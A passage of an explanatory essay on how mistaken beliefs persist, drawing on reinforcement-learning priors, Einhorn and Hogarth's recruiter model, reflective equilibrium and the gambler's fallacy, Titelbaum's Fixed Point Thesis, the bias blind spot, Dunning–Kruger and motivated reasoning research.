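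Leike and Hutter chose this prior to cause trouble, so their theorem doesn't show that a typical prior would do the same. But it does show that ruling nothing out isn't enough to guarantee that an agent learns to act well. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the result to a wider range of priors by pairing every environment with a twin that punishes disobedience.

A standard remedy is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, with probability equal to its credence in that hypothesis, and acts for a while as if it were true. With ε = 0.01, the agent would pick a hypothesis other than ν about once in every hundred picks. If it then pressed the other button and received any reward, its credence in ν would fall to zero.

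### Confidence in worthless judgment

False beliefs about one's own judgment can last for similar reasons. In *Behavioral Decision Theory*, Einhorn and Hogarth (1981) describe a model they published in 1978 to explain why people stay confident in judgments of little or no value.

Suppose a recruiter interviews 1,000 applicants and hires the 100 he likes best. His impressions are worthless, but 70% of all the applicants would do well in the job, so about 70 of his hires do. If the company trains new staff so well that 85 of the hires do well, his record looks even better. He never finds out that 630 of the 900 people he rejected would also have done well, even without the training. Einhorn and Hogarth call the effect of the training a treatment effect, because it comes from what people do after the judgment and doesn't show whether the judgment was right.

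The proportion of applicants he accepts also matters if his impressions have some slight value. Suppose half of all applicants would do well, and his ratings correlate only 0.2 with later performance. If both follow a bell curve, about 64% of the tenth he rates highest will do well. He could raise his success rate by accepting fewer applicants, without becoming a better judge. Einhorn and Hogarth found that overconfidence in poor judgment could arise and persist under a wide range of such conditions. They add that people tend to remember how often something happened and ignore how often it didn't, so the recruiter may not notice that half the information is missing.

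The best-known example is a waiter who thinks he can spot generous customers and gives them better service. If every customer tips 20% for good service and 10% for poor service, his predictions come true every evening. He therefore collects evidence for his belief, unlike the first manager in this section, who only lacked evidence against hers.

Hogarth later helped develop the distinction between "kind" and "wicked" learning environments. *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments* calls an environment kind if the information people learn from closely matches the situations in which they use it, and wicked if it doesn't. The recruiter learns from the people he hired and uses what he learns to judge everyone who applies. More practice won't fix that mismatch, but following up some rejected applicants would reduce it.

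### When experiments restore learning

The waiter could test his skill by giving good service to some customers he expects to be mean and poor service to an equal number he expects to be generous. The test may lose him some tips if he can spot generous people, but it costs him nothing on average if he can't. Einhorn and Hogarth doubt that people would always run such a test even if they understood the problem, because the possible loss is immediate.

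His experiment works because he separates how he treats people from what he expects of them. The instructor needs to do the same. He already gives both praise and criticism, but he chooses between them based on the performance. If he tossed a coin instead, performance would on average be the same after either one as before it. He would learn that his feedback has no effect, even if he still believed that each performance builds on the last.

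Dana needs to keep varying what she does. If someone made her alternate forever between 5 and 10 points of independence, her best-fitting estimate of the team would rise from 5 to about 9.4, even though she still thought of herself as an 11. Her predictions would also be off by almost a point whenever she set independence at 5, which might make her doubt her rating of herself. But she could learn from this only if she already thought a lower rating was possible. If the experiments became increasingly rare, her estimate would fall back towards 5.

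Someone who chooses freely may experiment too little, which is sometimes reasonable given her beliefs. Suppose the first manager thinks there is a 10% chance that the true success rate is 60% and a 90% chance that it is 30%. She would expect a ten-person trial to lose $34,000. If she plans to make another 100 hires, learning that the rate is 60% would be worth $200,000, but she sees only a 10% chance of that, so the trial is worth at most $20,000 in later profits, which is less than the expected loss. If she plans to make 1,000 hires, the trial could be worth up to $200,000, and she has good reason to pay for one large enough to settle the question.

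This calculation assumes that she can recover from a bad trial. The agent with the dogmatic prior thinks that it can't, and in some environments an agent with the same fear would be right. Random exploration would correct a groundless fear, but it would ruin the agent if the danger were real. The agent has always obeyed, so it can't tell from its own history which case it is in. The only safe way to find out is to learn what happened to someone else who disobeyed.

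## Does careful reflection remove a bad rule of inference?

Dana and the hiring manager could correct their beliefs only by acting differently and seeing what happened. A bad rule of inference should be easier to correct, because anyone can test it on imaginary cases. For example, someone who affirms the consequent concludes from a wet street that it rained. If she thinks of a burst pipe, she will probably reject that inference, and then she has to give up the rule behind it.

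The philosopher Nelson Goodman thought that people justify all their rules of inference in this way. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, he wrote that we amend a rule if it leads to an inference we are unwilling to accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to amend. We go back and forth until our rules and our judgments about particular inferences agree, and Goodman held that neither needs any justification beyond this agreement. He admitted that this looks circular but called the circle virtuous. John Rawls later adapted the method to ethics and called it "reflective equilibrium".

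A person is in reflective equilibrium when further reflection would not change their rules or judgments. Reflection exposes an error only when a rule conflicts with a judgment. If both are wrong in the same way, they agree, and the person sees no reason to change either.

### The gambler's fallacy

In craps, players bet on the total of two dice. The chance of a seven is one in six on every throw, whatever came before, but many players believe that a seven becomes more likely the longer it has failed to appear. This mistake, called the gambler's fallacy, is easy to confuse with the true claim that a long series of throws will probably include a seven. Before anyone throws, the chance of at least one seven in eleven throws is 87%. After ten throws without a seven, the chance of one on the eleventh is still 17%.

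In *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity*, Stich (1988) restates a counterexample to Goodman's account of justification that he and Richard Nisbett published in 1980. A dice player thinks a seven is due after ten rolls without one. He accepts the general rule behind this thought when someone spells it out, and he judges other runs of bad luck as the rule requires. He is therefore in reflective equilibrium, and on Goodman's account he has all the justification he needs, a conclusion few people would accept.

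Some nineteenth-century logic textbooks taught versions of the same rule. Henry Coppée wrote in 1874 that if a face of a die has not come up in very many throws, its chances grow "stronger and stronger, until they approach very near to certainty". Stich lists other mistakes that might survive reflection, such as judging a sequence of events to be more probable than one of the events in it.

Stich treats whether people would keep bad rules of inference after careful thought as an empirical question. His evidence is suggestive but incomplete, because experiments in which people commit a fallacy don't show that they would still endorse it after hearing the objections. Coppée's textbook is better evidence, since he stated a fallacious rule in general terms and applied it to an example, but we don't know how hard he had looked for objections.

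Stich expects further research to support him, but he thinks his argument needs only a possible case. He takes Goodman to be explaining what justification is, and such an explanation has to hold in every possible case. It fails if someone could reach equilibrium while accepting the gambler's fallacy and still lack justification, even if no real gambler ever has. A defender of Goodman could insist that such a gambler would be justified. Stich has heard people say this in conversation but knows of nobody who has argued for it in print.

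### Wider reflection, experts and evidence

A stricter test would make the player consider his other beliefs too, including his views about physics and knowledge. Philosophers call the result wide reflective equilibrium. It would help a player who believes that earlier throws of the dice can't affect the next one, because that belief conflicts with his rule. But a player who believes that fate evens things out would become more comfortable with his rule. Stich suspects that wide reflection may even encourage bad rules, because many people are deeply attached to strange philosophical views. He concedes that real counterexamples are harder to find, but only because it is hard to tell whether anyone is in wide equilibrium.

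In 1980 Stich and Nisbett proposed a different repair, that a rule is justified if it would be in equilibrium for the people we regard as experts. By 1988 Stich had given this up. If we define experts as people who reason well, we assume what we were trying to explain. If we choose them by reputation, they may all be wrong, and some groups will choose a charismatic guru. For example, a student in 1874 could reasonably have regarded his logic textbook's author as an expert, even if the book taught a bad rule of inference.

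A more promising view treats equilibrium as evidence that a rule is good. Stich mentions this view but sets it aside, and his counterexample doesn't refute it, because a test can be useful even if some bad rules pass. As with a method's approval of itself, the test's value depends on how often bad rules pass, and finding that out requires another way to tell good rules from bad. With dice, a player can check a rule by recording the next roll after ten misses. In 600 such cases, he should expect about 100 sevens.

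Stich's larger complaint is about the standards of justification themselves. He imagines two cultures that reason in very different ways, each meeting its own standards for justified belief. Those standards would not help anyone choose between the two ways of reasoning. He suggests asking instead whether a way of reasoning gives people other things they value, such as true beliefs, accurate predictions or happiness. The gambler's rule could fail this test even if it passed Goodman's, because its predictions about dice can turn out to be wrong.

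### Do different people reach the same equilibrium?

A bad starting rule would do little lasting harm if reflection led everyone to the same, correct conclusions. Philosophers have used computer models to study whether people would converge.

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, model one person who accepts certain sentences, her commitments, and looks for a theory, a set of principles that implies them. They give each combination of commitments and theory a score:

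score = α_A × account + α_S × systematicity + α_F × faithfulness

Account measures how closely the theory's consequences match her commitments. Systematicity is higher when the theory has fewer principles and more consequences, and faithfulness measures how much of her initial commitments she has kept. The three weights, written α, add up to 1. She chooses the best-scoring theory for her commitments, then the best-scoring commitments for that theory, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. She always reaches a fixed point, because the score never falls and there are finitely many combinations of theory and commitments.

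In a test with seven sentences and their negations, 95% of 500 random starting points led to the highest score available from that start. In another example, reflection removed a contradiction among a person's four initial commitments. These results support the idea that reflection improves people's beliefs in some respects. But the score doesn't depend on whether the sentences are true, so a gambler with a neat rule that implies all his judgments could score as well as someone who understands dice.

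The same starting point can even lead to contradictory conclusions. In another example, the person begins with five commitments. One principle implies the first three and contradicts the fourth, while a rival principle implies the last three and contradicts the second. The two can't both be true, but they score equally well, and random choices during the process determine which one she ends up with. The philosopher Richard Brandt complained that reflective equilibrium seems only to reshuffle people's initial prejudices. In this model, the weight on faithfulness affects how far his complaint holds.

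Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, simulated ten people who reflect separately. Each case they consider has five yes-or-no features, and each person's rule consists of a central example and a limit on how far other cases may differ from it. This allows 128 rules, excluding those that accept everything or nothing. When a rule conflicts with someone's intuition about a case, she can change the example, change the limit, drop the intuition or return to the case later. Everyone in the model is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, but when the ten people started with different rules, they reached close to ten different equilibria on average.

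Even people who started with the same rule tended to diverge, and they diverged more when they had more intuitions, because each conflict gave them another chance to revise in different directions. They came close to agreement only when they also shared much else, including the order in which they considered cases and how they tended to resolve conflicts. Baumgaertner and Lassiter think real people are very unlikely to share so much.

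Later results are more encouraging. In *Reflective equilibrium*, Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025) describe two studies. In the first, Andreas Freivogel ran a large simulation using the 2021 model. People with different initial views rarely reached exactly the same position, but reflection brought their positions closer together and made them less likely to be incompatible. In the second, Baumgaertner and Lassiter let people see how others had classified each case, and groups that communicated more were more likely to settle on one rule. However, people who follow each other's precedents can also come to share an error, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between people who worked alone.

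Brun and colleagues also summarise Folke Tersman's proposal that, on moral questions, a person should set aside any judgment that equally competent people reject before she starts to reflect. This would exclude many disputed errors, but it would also exclude some correct judgments and leave her with fewer judgments for deciding between rival theories.

### Titelbaum's thesis

Tersman assumes that people should become less confident when equally good judges disagree with them. Titelbaum, in *Rationality's Fixed Point*, denies this for someone who reasoned correctly. According to his Fixed Point Thesis, mistakes about what rationality requires are failures of rationality. Ordinary false beliefs can be rational, such as a juror's belief that an innocent man is guilty when someone has planted convincing evidence. But according to Titelbaum, no evidence can make it rational to be wrong about what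 a given body of evidence supports.

Titelbaum uses "fixed point" to mean that truths about rationality stay the same whatever evidence a person receives. The gambler's rule is a fixed point in the mathematical sense, since the gambler's own reflection leaves it unchanged, but if Titelbaum is right, accepting it is still irrational. He leaves room for an exception when the truth is too obscure for the person to see.

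Titelbaum starts from a principle that most philosophers accept, that it is irrational to hold a belief that you consider irrational. Suppose Rosa's evidence requires her to think that the chance of a seven is one in six, but her logic teacher tells her that it is irrational to think this after ten rolls without a seven. If she believed him and gave up the figure, she would lack a belief that rationality requires. If she believed him but kept it, she would hold a belief that she considered irrational. She would be irrational either way, so believing him can't be rational.

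Brian Weatherson rejects the starting principle, at least for actions. He imagines Frances, whose brilliant professors have given her strong reasons to think that lying is always wrong. A man with an axe asks where her flatmate is. Weatherson thinks she should lie, and should also believe that lying is wrong. Titelbaum replies that what she should do can't conflict with what she should believe about it. If the professors' expertise is a good reason to believe them, it is also a reason to do as they advise. And if she has a decisive reason to lie, that reason also counts against what they told her.

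One could also object that the teacher's testimony changes what Rosa's evidence supports, so one in six is no longer the right answer for her. Titelbaum answers that the teacher told her one in six was wrong all along, not that his testimony made it wrong. If it is rational for her to believe that, it can be rational for her to be wrong about what her earlier evidence required.

The thesis has its most surprising consequences when people disagree. Titelbaum imagines Greg and Ben, who know they are equally good at drawing conclusions. They work on the same arithmetic problem, and Greg gets it right while Ben makes a mistake. Many philosophers think Greg should suspend judgment when he learns that Ben disagrees. The disagreement is higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how well he reasoned, and they think it should lower his confidence even though he reasoned correctly. Titelbaum thinks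 Greg should keep his answer.

A calculation shows why the opposing view is attractive. Suppose Greg and Ben disagree about a yes-or-no question, and each independently gets such questions right 95% of the time. Anyone who knows only this should think Greg has a 50% chance of being right. If a third person who is just as reliable sides with Ben, Greg's chance falls to 5%.

Titelbaum accepts that his view applies even if a thousand experts contradict Greg. If they persuaded Greg that the original problem supported the opposite answer, he would be mistaken about what his evidence required, which is irrational according to the thesis. Titelbaum argues that a thousand experts differ only in degree from a single peer like Ben, so Greg shouldn't give way to Ben either. Someone who finds it obvious that Greg should listen to the thousand can reverse the argument and reject the thesis.

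The natural objection is that Greg can't tell that he is the one who got it right. Titelbaum answers that his principle applies only to people who reasoned correctly, and that it isn't meant to help them check whether they did. That is a fair defence of a standard for evaluating beliefs, which is what he says he is offering, but it doesn't help Ben. Ben also thinks he reasoned correctly, so if he tries to follow the principle he will keep his mistake. Similarly, the gambler can't use the thesis to discover his error, even though we can use it to criticise him.

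### Reflecting alone and with others

Hilary Kornblith doubts that reflection deserves the trust philosophers place in it. According to Ambardekar's *On The Epistemic Value of Reflection* (2024), one of Kornblith's arguments in his 2012 book *On Reflection* is that people often don't know why they believe what they do, so they can't check their real reasons. In a 1977 study by Nisbett and Wilson, people comparing stockings chose those at the right end of the display about four times as often as those at the left. When asked why, they mentioned things like the knit or the workmanship.

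Ambardekar replies that people can improve a belief without knowing where it came from. He imagines a detective who suspects a butler but can't reliably tell why. If the detective goes through the evidence again and sees that it points to a businessman, he can correct his mistake without working out why he made it. Ambardekar contrasts him with a second detective, whose suspicion comes from racial prejudice. That detective asks himself whether his reasons are good, wrongly decides that they are, and keeps his false belief. The first case shows that introspection isn't always necessary, but it doesn't show how often people read the evidence fairly the second time.

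Kornblith also argues that reflection usually leaves people's beliefs as they were, or makes people more sure of them, because they look for supporting evidence and judge opposing evidence more harshly. He describes much reflection as self-congratulation. Ambardekar grants this for people who reflect alone, but argues that the evidence doesn't extend to people who reflect together. Other people raise objections that a person wouldn't have thought of, and experiments suggest that people criticise each other's arguments better than their own.

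Ambardekar cites results from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which has three questions with tempting wrong answers. One question is how long 100 machines would take to make 100 widgets if five machines make five widgets in five minutes. Most people say 100 minutes, but each machine makes one widget in five minutes, so the answer is five minutes. According to figures he takes from the writer David McRaney, 83% of people who take the test alone get at least one question wrong, but nobody does in groups of three or more. Groups probably do well on this test because the right answer is easy to recognise once someone explains it. But people sometimes become more entrenched when others disagree with them about religion, politics or morality.

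Ambardekar thinks reflecting with others works best when people approach a problem in different ways, or when institutions organise criticism, as scientific journals do through peer review. He doesn't claim that it is reliable overall. Suppose one craps player in four understands why a seven is never due and can convince anyone who listens. A random group of three players has a 58% chance of including such a person, and a group of ten has a 94% chance. But players who meet because they all like to bet on overdue sevens may have nobody to correct them, and Ambardekar acknowledges that discussion among like-minded people tends to make their views more extreme.

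## Why do people accept their own bad arguments?

People seem to judge other people's arguments more strictly than their own, but this is hard to show by comparing the two, because other people's arguments may actually be worse. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) avoided this problem by having people judge their own arguments while believing that a stranger had written them.

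In the researchers' first experiment, 237 Americans solved five short logic problems online and explained each answer. NHPR's *The Selective Laziness Of Human Reasoning* (2016) gives an example. A fruit and vegetable shop sells apples and other produce, and none of the apples are organic. It follows that some of the fruits are not organic, but not that none of them are, since the pears might be. Suppose Maya picks the wrong answer and writes, "Apples are fruit, and the apples aren't organic."

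Immediately afterwards, she sees all five problems again, each with a reminder of her answer and with someone else's answer and argument, and she can change her answer. On four problems the reminder is accurate. On the other, it is false. She had answered wrongly, but she reads that she gave the right answer and that a stranger gave her wrong one, supported by her own argument. If she had originally been right, she would have read that she gave the most common wrong answer.

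This trick relies on choice blindness, people's frequent failure to notice when someone swaps their choice for another. In an earlier experiment, researchers secretly reversed people's answers to moral questions. More than half of the participants often missed the switch and argued in detail for the opposite of their original answers.

A second experiment, with 174 people, added a step at the start in which they gave a quick, intuitive answer before arguing for it.

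| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Said afterwards that they had noticed a swap | 53% | 46% |
| Rejected their own argument | 56% | 58% |
| Rejected it when their answer had been wrong | 66% | 69% |
| Rejected it when their answer had been right | 41% | 43% |
| Right answers before judging the argument | 41% | 43% |
| Right answers afterwards | 62% | 64% |

*All rows except the first cover only people who did not notice the swap.*

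The second experiment also showed that people do little to check an argument while writing it. They could change their quick answer at that point, but 141 kept it and only 23 changed it. They changed right answers about as often as wrong ones (13% and 17%). Among those who later missed the swap, the share with the right answer fell from 53% to 43% after they argued for their answers, so a second look at the problem does not by itself explain why they did better later.

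The later improvement is less impressive than it looks, because everyone who had been wrong now saw the right answer presented as their own. In the first experiment, 59% of those who missed the swap had been wrong, so 59% would have ended up right if they had all kept the answer they thought was theirs without reading any arguments. In fact, 62% did. In the second experiment, 57% would have been right this way, and 64% actually were.

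Loyalty to an answer they had supposedly given earlier could also explain why people rejected so many arguments. But it can't explain why they rejected arguments for wrong answers about 25 percentage points more often than arguments for right ones. That gap is the best evidence that they were judging well, though part of it may come from people simply recognising the right answer when they see it next to the wrong one, rather than from scrutinising the arguments.

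The results also leave out the participants who noticed the swap, about half of the total. People who had answered correctly were more likely to notice (64% against 41% in the first experiment), so those who remained had made more mistakes than the whole group. Adjusting for this alone would lower the first experiment's rejection rate only from 56% to about 53%. But people who don't recognise an argument they wrote a few minutes ago may not have thought much about it, and people who do recognise theirs may be more attached to them. If none of the people who noticed would have rejected their arguments had they failed to recognise them, the rate for the whole group would be only 26%.

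Some of those people probably hadn't noticed anything. Only 32% could identify which of the five problems the researchers had altered, and 20% would have been right by guessing. The experiments show that many people will reject an argument they have just made, more often when it is bad, but they don't establish that most people would.

### What reasoning may be for

One of the researchers, Hugo Mercier, already had a theory that predicts this pattern. In *Why do humans reason?*, Mercier and Sperber (2011) propose that reasoning evolved mainly to help people persuade each other and judge each other's attempts at persuasion. People depend heavily on what others tell them, but others may be lying or mistaken, so listeners consider how far they trust the speaker and whether the message fits what they already believe. A speaker whose word isn't enough can start from things the listener accepts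 and show that the conclusion follows from them.

If this is what reasoning is for, a speaker has little reason to criticise her own arguments. If a weak argument convinces her listener, she doesn't need to find a better one. If it doesn't, she can use his objection to improve it. But a listener who was equally uncritical would often be misled, so we should expect people to examine other people's arguments more carefully than their own. This works well in conversation, but someone who reasons alone has nobody to object, and may settle for the first argument she thinks of.

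The more traditional view is that reasoning exists to correct our intuitions. Mercier and Sperber object that people who reason about an intuition tend to find excuses for it. They accept that reasoning has other uses, just as people can run on feet better adapted for walking. Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, grants that reasoning may have evolved for argument, but thinks people later came to use it for reflection and for decisions with serious consequences. The results with swapped arguments can't settle this dispute, because people could be lenient with their own arguments under either account.

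A simpler explanation of the experiments is that people are less critical of an argument when they agree with its conclusion, whoever makes it. Evans and two colleagues reported in 1983 that people are worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones when they agree with the conclusion. Trouche and colleagues treat this as a more general description of their finding. The swap made Maya think both that a stranger had written the argument and that she disagreed with its conclusion, so we can't tell which belief made her more critical. Researchers could find out by telling her that the argument came from a stranger who gave the same answer she did. If she accepted it, agreement would be the more likely cause of her leniency, and we should expect a colleague who shares her opinion to miss the same flaws.

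Ownership seems to have some effect by itself. Gregg, Mahadevan and Sedikides (2017), in *The SPOT Effect*, told some participants that a theory was theirs, though they had neither invented nor chosen it. As the evidence came in, these people were more inclined to think the theory was true. According to Improbable Research's *Introducing the SPOT effect* (2016), the effects in three experiments ranged from 0.23 to 0.34 standard deviations, which psychologists consider small. If the ratings follow a bell curve and we randomly pair someone who was told the theory was theirs with someone who wasn't, the first person would rate it higher less than 60% of the time.

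### The bias blind spot

Maya's trouble would be less serious if she knew that she was too easy on her own arguments. But people tend to think they are less biased than others, a tendency psychologists call the bias blind spot. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) asked 24 Stanford students about eight biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 on average and the average American's at 6.75. The gap was smaller when another 30 students compared themselves with their classmates: they rated themselves at 5.05 and their classmates at 5.85.

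Pronin and colleagues then asked 91 students to compare themselves with other Stanford students on traits such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average overall. These 79 then read that most people overrate themselves in this way. Only 24% of them accepted that they had done so, while 63% said their ratings were accurate and 13% said they had been too modest. Some of them really were better than average, but it is very unlikely that all of the three-quarters who denied overrating themselves were right.

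In another study, pairs of students took a bogus test of social intelligence. The researchers told one student in each pair, chosen at random, that she had done well and the other that she had done badly. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the supposedly successful student thought the test was more valid than her partner did. The students in these pairs thought the scores had influenced their partners' opinions of the test more than their own (4.30 versus 3.57 on a scale from 1 to 7). Nearly all of this difference came from those who thought they had done well. Those who thought they had done badly rated the influence on their partners at 3.60 and on themselves at 3.40.

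Pronin (2007) names two main causes of the blind spot, apart from the wish to think well of oneself. One is that people assume they see the world as it is, so they think anyone who disagrees must be biased. The other is that people look inward for signs of their own bias, though bias mostly works outside awareness. Psychologists call this excessive trust in introspection the introspection illusion. For example, the shoppers who favoured stockings at the right-hand end of the display could search their thoughts for an influence of position and find only opinions about the knit. They would have found the same thing if position had made no difference, so the search was no evidence that they were unbiased.

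If this account is right, people should be more honest about faults they can notice. The 30 students did not claim to be less prone than their classmates to procrastination, fear of public speaking or underestimating how long a task will take. But with so few students, the study could easily have missed a small difference.

Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the survey in 2021 with 969 people in three samples from Hong Kong and the United States. FORRT's *The Bias Blind Spot*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, gives the combined results. People again rated themselves as less biased than others, with a large standardised difference of −1.00. They also rated themselves as less prone to the three everyday faults, with a difference of −0.34, so FORRT lists the outcome as mixed. The gap was still larger for biases than for everyday faults, as the introspection account predicts.

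### Is the blind spot a failure of self-knowledge?

If everyone in a group accurately rated themselves and the group's average member, the two sets of ratings would have the same average. The gap between them therefore shows that some ratings are wrong, but people might be right about themselves and too harsh on everyone else.

Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, argue that the surveys encourage people to rate themselves as less biased than average. In a typical survey, researchers first explain that, according to psychologists, people show a certain bias. They then ask how strongly the average person shows it. Someone who trusts the researchers will give a high rating, because they have just told her the answer. But they have told her nothing about herself in particular, so she can rate herself lower without any error of introspection.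 Mandel and colleagues call this the conversational processes hypothesis.

Two experiments with a total of 1,057 people tested the conversational hypothesis and two other explanations. Participants showed a blind spot for every bias in the surveys. As the conversational hypothesis predicts, ratings of other people varied less than self-ratings and were more often above the middle of the scale. In the first experiment, 74% of participants gave others an average rating above the midpoint, and 50% gave themselves one. In the second, the figures were 78% and 62%.

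The introspection account did worse. In the second experiment, participants rated how much they had tried to look inside someone's head and how much they had considered the way people generally behave. Under this account, they should have relied more on looking inward when judging themselves, but they said they relied more on general behaviour for both themselves and others, though the difference was smaller for themselves. Their relative reliance on introspection explained only about 1% of the variation in the size of the blind spot. However, this test depends on people's reports of how they reached a judgment, which the introspection account itself gives us reason to distrust.

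People who scored higher on a test of cognitive ability had slightly larger blind spots (a correlation of 0.20 in both experiments). Mandel and colleagues also measured six actual biases to test the remaining explanation, that people with a large blind spot really are less biased. Lower susceptibility to those biases did not account for the link, so people with higher cognitive ability apparently claim more immunity to bias than they have.

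Mandel and colleagues conclude that the conversational hypothesis has the most support. Their evidence is fairly weak, though, because a real blind spot would also lead more people to rate others above the midpoint than to rate themselves above it. A better test would be to change what the survey says about people in general and check whether the gap changes too.

The first group of Stanford students also rated one of their parents, whom they considered about as biased as themselves. Mandel and colleagues count this in favour of their hypothesis, since a claim about people in general is less informative about someone you know well. The result is harder to reconcile with the introspection account, because the students couldn't look inside their parents' minds.

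*Everyone I Don't Like Is Biased* (2026) found that participants rated themselves as much less biased than the average respondent or someone they knew and disliked, but no less biased than someone they knew and liked. Democrats and Republicans rated themselves as somewhat less biased than members of their own party and much less biased than their opponents. Participants' feelings about the person they were rating helped explain these differences. The conversational hypothesis can't easily explain the result for the disliked acquaintance, because a statement about people in general applies equally to friends and enemies.

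Cruz and Mata (2025), in *Motivated bias blind spot*, found that people also care how a bias makes them look. The blind spot was smaller when a description of a bias emphasised its good outcomes instead of its bad ones. Together with the 2026 results, this makes it likely that much of the blind spot is ordinary favouritism. People see fewer faults in those they like, and they usually like themselves. This would still be a failure of self-knowledge, since liking someone is poor evidence that they reason well. But teaching people to distrust introspection might not do much to correct it.

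Sometimes people know they are biased and don't mind. Cusimano and Lombrozo found that people feel justified in believing morally desirable claims even when they think they lack evidence for them. Telling these people they are biased would give them no new information.

A blind spot may also make other errors harder to correct. *Judgement and Decision Making*, a textbook chapter by Yang, Hitti and colleagues (2025), cites a 2015 study which found that people with stronger blind spots were more likely to ignore advice and gained less from training meant to reduce their biases. The blind spot may not be the cause, since a stubborn person might both deny her biases and resist advice.

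### The Dunning–Kruger effect

In 1999 Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that people with the least skill overrate themselves the most. They tested students on humour, grammar and logic. Students in the bottom quarter scored at about the 12th percentile on average, but guessed they were at about the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning proposed that this happens because recognising a good answer takes the same skill as producing one.

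Critics reply that much the same pattern would appear if everyone were equally bad at judging themselves. If every student guessed they were at the 65th percentile, those in the bottom quarter, who average about the 12th percentile, would overrate themselves by about 53 points. Those in the top quarter, who average about the 88th, would underrate themselves by about 23. Luck adds to the effect, because some students land in the bottom quarter after an unusually bad day, and their guesses may have been reasonable estimates of how they normally perform.

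Later studies have tried to correct for this statistical problem. In 2020, Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski compared 929 people's estimates of their own intelligence with their test scores. After the correction, they found little sign that low scorers judged themselves less accurately. In 2021, Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths modelled how people estimate their scores from their sense of which answers were right. They found that low scorers on tests of grammar and logic were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Low scorers do tend to overrate themselves, and on some tasks this seems to be partly because they can't recognise their mistakes, but the large gap in the original results greatly exaggerates the effect of that inability.

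## Why do some beliefs survive contrary evidence?

A man who hopes his daughter will become a professional violinist needs reasons to believe she will, and he can usually find some. He remembers the concert she played well and forgets the two she played badly. When one teacher praises her and another doesn't, he wonders whether the second heard her on a bad day, but never whether the first heard her on a good one. Once he has enough reasons to satisfy himself, he stops looking. But if she can't play a scale in tune, these reasons won't persuade him that she is ready for an orchestra.

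Beliefs can survive contrary evidence through what psychologists call motivated reasoning. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, used the term for reasoning in which a wish about the outcome affects how people think. The wish may be to get the right answer or to reach a particular conclusion. When people want a particular conclusion, Kunda proposed, they try to build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits". They feel objective because they don't notice that they have consulted only part of what they know and might have justified the opposite conclusion just as well.

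Kunda's best evidence that people search their memories selectively comes from an experiment she ran with Rasyid Sanitioso and Geoffrey Fong. They led some people to think introversion was desirable and others to think extraversion was. Those who wanted to be introverts recalled more occasions when they had been shy or quiet. In a related experiment, extraverts who heard that introversion was an advantage rated themselves as less extraverted, but their memories limited how far their beliefs could shift, and they still rated themselves as much more extraverted than introverts did.

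People also check unwelcome arguments more thoroughly. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) reports two experiments in which people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, tried harder to refute them and judged them weaker.

Wanting to be accurate often reduces bias. Kunda cites experiments in which people showed less bias if they knew, before seeing the evidence, that they would have to justify their judgments to others. But it doesn't help someone who sincerely prefers a bad method. In one study, people who expected to justify themselves thought harder, which made them let irrelevant details affect their predictions more. The gambler who thinks a seven is due would have the same trouble if he applied his rule more carefully.

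Part of Kunda's case now looks weaker. She relied on experiments in which people argued against their own views and then moved towards what they had said. Earlier researchers had found that this happened only when people felt free to refuse, which suggested that they were protecting their self-image. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) discuss a replication across many laboratories in which people's attitudes shifted, but there was no significant difference between those given a free choice and those given little choice.

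### Mixed evidence about the death penalty

*Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) reports the most famous experiment on contrary evidence. The participants were 24 students who strongly supported the death penalty and 24 who strongly opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the penalty deters crime and one finding that it doesn't. For each study, the students saw the result first, then the methods, criticisms and the replies to them.

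On a scale from −8 to 8, students who supported the death penalty rated the study that found a deterrent effect 3.2 points more convincing than the other study, while opponents rated it 2.2 points less convincing. Psychologists call this biased assimilation. The students also reported how their support for the death penalty had changed.

| What the students had just read | Change among supporters | Change among opponents |
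|---|---|---|
| Result: the penalty deters | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| Methods and criticisms of that study | +0.8 | −0.9 |
| Result: the penalty doesn't deter | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Methods and criticisms of that study | +0.7 | −0.8 |

*Positive numbers mean more support for the death penalty.*

After seeing only a study's result, both groups moved towards the view it supported. The details gave them something to criticise, and after reading them each group moved towards its original view, whichever side the study supported. By the end, supporters said they were 1.5 points more in favour than at the start, and opponents said they were 1.7 points more against. This is attitude polarisation, in which people on opposite sides see the same evidence and move further apart.

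The experiment relied on the students' own reports, and people may not know how much their views have changed. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated it online. People who read one study on each side again showed biased assimilation and reported polarisation. For a better test, Guess and Coppock also randomly assigned other people to read two studies that found deterrence, two that found the opposite, or studies with no clear result, then compared everyone's beliefs on a seven-point scale. *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, a later list of corrections, gives the number of participants as 686.

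Death penalty supporters who read two studies in favour of deterrence ended up about one point more convinced of it than supporters who read two against. The difference among opponents was almost the same. Support for the death penalty changed less, by about 0.7 points among supporters and 0.2 among opponents, so people may have accepted a fact without changing their minds about the policy. In this and two other experiments, on gun control and the minimum wage, 23 of the 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the information. These are group averages, so a few people may still have moved the other way.

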